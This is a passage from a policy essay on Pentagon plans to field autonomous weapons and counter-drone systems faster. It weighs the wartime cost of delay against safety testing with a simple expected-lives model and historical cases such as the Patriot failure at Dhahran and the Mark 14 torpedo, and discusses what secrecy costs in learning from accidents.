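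National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command himself, but that the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. A Senate committee's bill for a similar command would give it its own authority over operational tests, so testers would work for the organisation whose success depends on fielding drones quickly. Those testers would at least understand how troops fight, and troops have good reason to reject a drone that fails them, but they are less likely to notice if a drone that works well for them sometimes hits civilians.

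Support in Congress looked doubtful in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress does not act, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has, according to the November memo.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provided a limited outside check in October. It surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. KJZZ also reports that the division that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early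 stage. The GAO could see the evidence and publish its findings, but it could not stop a project. The Pentagon agreed with its two recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

### The argument from urgency

Hegseth's policies rest on a serious argument. Peacetime safety review treats "not yet" as a cautious answer, but in war it can kill people too. Written out in full, the reasoning is this:

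1. An enemy adapts in weeks and gains from every month that a new defence spends under review.
2. Soldiers and civilians whom the defence would have protected die in the meantime.
3. Tests cannot reproduce a war, so early use teaches more than further review.
4. Engineers can correct the remaining faults as they appear.
5. Officials should therefore count delay as a risk and approve a system when waiting would cost more lives than using it.

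A past case supports this argument. In February 2005 US Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 heavily armoured vehicles to protect them from roadside bombs. Large numbers arrived only in 2007, after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles his top priority, and many troops died in lighter vehicles in the meantime. Drones are also a real threat. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. In January 2026 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* called for urgent action to protect American bases.

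Two weeks before a Patriot battery failed to stop the Scud that struck Dhahran, Israeli forces had told the Americans that the system's timing drifted after eight hours of continuous running. Engineers corrected the software within days, but the new version didn't reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

Each step of the argument is nevertheless open to challenge.

Delay helps an enemy, but safety reviews may not be its main cause. Hegseth's memo also targets radio-frequency permissions and approvals to connect equipment to networks, and speeding those up need not weaken any safety check. At Dhahran, restarting the computer every few hours would have corrected the timing and prevented the deaths, and this needed no one's approval. The Army sent a warning about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was.

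A delay in approval causes deaths only if the new equipment works and is better than what people already have. This was hard to establish for the armoured vehicles. Gates credited them with saving thousands of lives, while the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in 2012 that they had protected troops no better than cheaper vehicles with medium armour. An untested weapon can also endanger its own users. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which ran too deep and often failed to explode. The Navy bureau that had designed, built and tested it blamed the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes fired through a fishing net, and the holes showed that they ran about 11 feet too deep. The test took days and needed no elaborate equipment, but someone outside the bureau had to run it.

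Early use teaches some lessons more easily than others. A crew quickly notices when a drone misses tanks, but it may never learn that a van the drone destroyed was carrying a family. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the leaders of the drone project wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity.

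Engineers cannot wait for a fault to appear before correcting it if its first appearance would do irreparable harm. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote in his June letter that an accident with an autonomous weapon could also lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. That possibility would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident deliberately by exploiting hastily fielded systems.

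The conclusion survives these objections in a weaker form. Delay is a risk, and officials should count it, provided they count the risk of acting with the same care. Suppose a defence would save s lives a month, and a review takes m months. The review has a probability p of finding a flaw that would otherwise kill L people over the system's life, whether soldiers, allies or civilians. The review saves more lives than it costs when

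pL > sm

If the defence would save two lives a month, six people would die during a three-month review who could have been saved. With a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would kill 40 people, the review would save four lives on average, so it would not be worth the delay. During a ten-day review, only about 0.7 lives would be lost, and even a 2.5% chance of finding the flaw would save one on average, so skipping review altogether would be a mistake. If the army planned to put the same software in thousands of weapons and the flaw could kill 400 people, the three-month review would save 40 lives on average and be well worth the delay.

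Nobody knows these numbers well, but the calculation shows why one deadline cannot suit every system. Ten days may be reasonable for a jammer that soldiers can switch off, but is much harder to defend for a fleet of autonomous weapons that share one model. Temporary approval can help in both cases if it limits how many weapons forces may use or where they may use them.

### Why civil regulators face a different problem

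Aviation and rail regulators also face pressure to hurry. Boeing rushed to design the 737 MAX because Airbus's updated A320 was winning orders. But delaying a new airliner mostly costs money, because airlines keep flying their approved aircraft and passengers face no enemy attack in the meantime.

Delays in civil systems can also lead to deaths when the new equipment is a safety measure. The NTSB counted more than 300 deaths since 1969 in accidents that automatic train protection would have prevented. Congress ordered railways to install it on most main lines by 2015 but later gave them until 2020. Much of that delay came from cost and technical difficulty rather than a regulator demanding more proof. Railways could also reduce the risk in the meantime with lower speeds and existing signals, while an army under attack has fewer ways to lower its exposure.

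### What secrecy costs

Armed forces have good reason to keep some faults secret. If a target recogniser misses vehicles under a certain kind of net, an enemy who reads the accident report can use such nets to hide its vehicles. A civil regulator can publish most faults because few people can exploit them, though aviation authorities also withhold some security details.

Secrecy makes patterns in accidents harder to see. Suppose five forces use the same model, and investigators would recognise a flaw after three similar accidents. If each force keeps its records to itself, there could be ten accidents, two in each force, before anyone recognises the flaw. With shared records, investigators would recognise it after the third. Sharing is especially valuable for learned components, because copies of a model fail in the same ways.

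The Israeli warning about the Patriot shows that allies can share such information even during a war. The American armed forces can also separate learning from blame. After a serious aircraft accident, the Air Force normally holds a confidential safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak freely, and a second one whose report it can publish. The services have found it harder to learn from one another. In 2020 a national commission on military aviation safety recommended a joint council to bring together their accident data and safety work, and Congress created one.

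Hegseth's counter-drone memo may help, because under it Task Force 401 will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). If one service learns that a jammer disrupts a nearby airport's equipment, the others should be able to find out before they install the same jammer. The store will be useful only if units report failures as readily as approvals, and a unit that wants its equipment quickly may hesitate to report a failure. American civil aviation dealt with a similar reluctance in 1976 by having NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collect their confidential reports. The Pentagon has announced no comparable arrangement for target recognisers built with machine learning.

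Britain has shown that a defence ministry can publish detailed accident inquiries. Five of its Watchkeeper surveillance drones crashed between 2014 and 2018, and the Ministry of Defence released the inquiry reports with some passages removed. These were accidents in testing and training, which are easier to discuss than a strike that killed civilians. The Pentagon is still withholding its inquiry into the strike on the Minab school. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, so allied officers need to know whether staff relied on the software for warnings it did not give, but the public does not know whether the Pentagon has told them.
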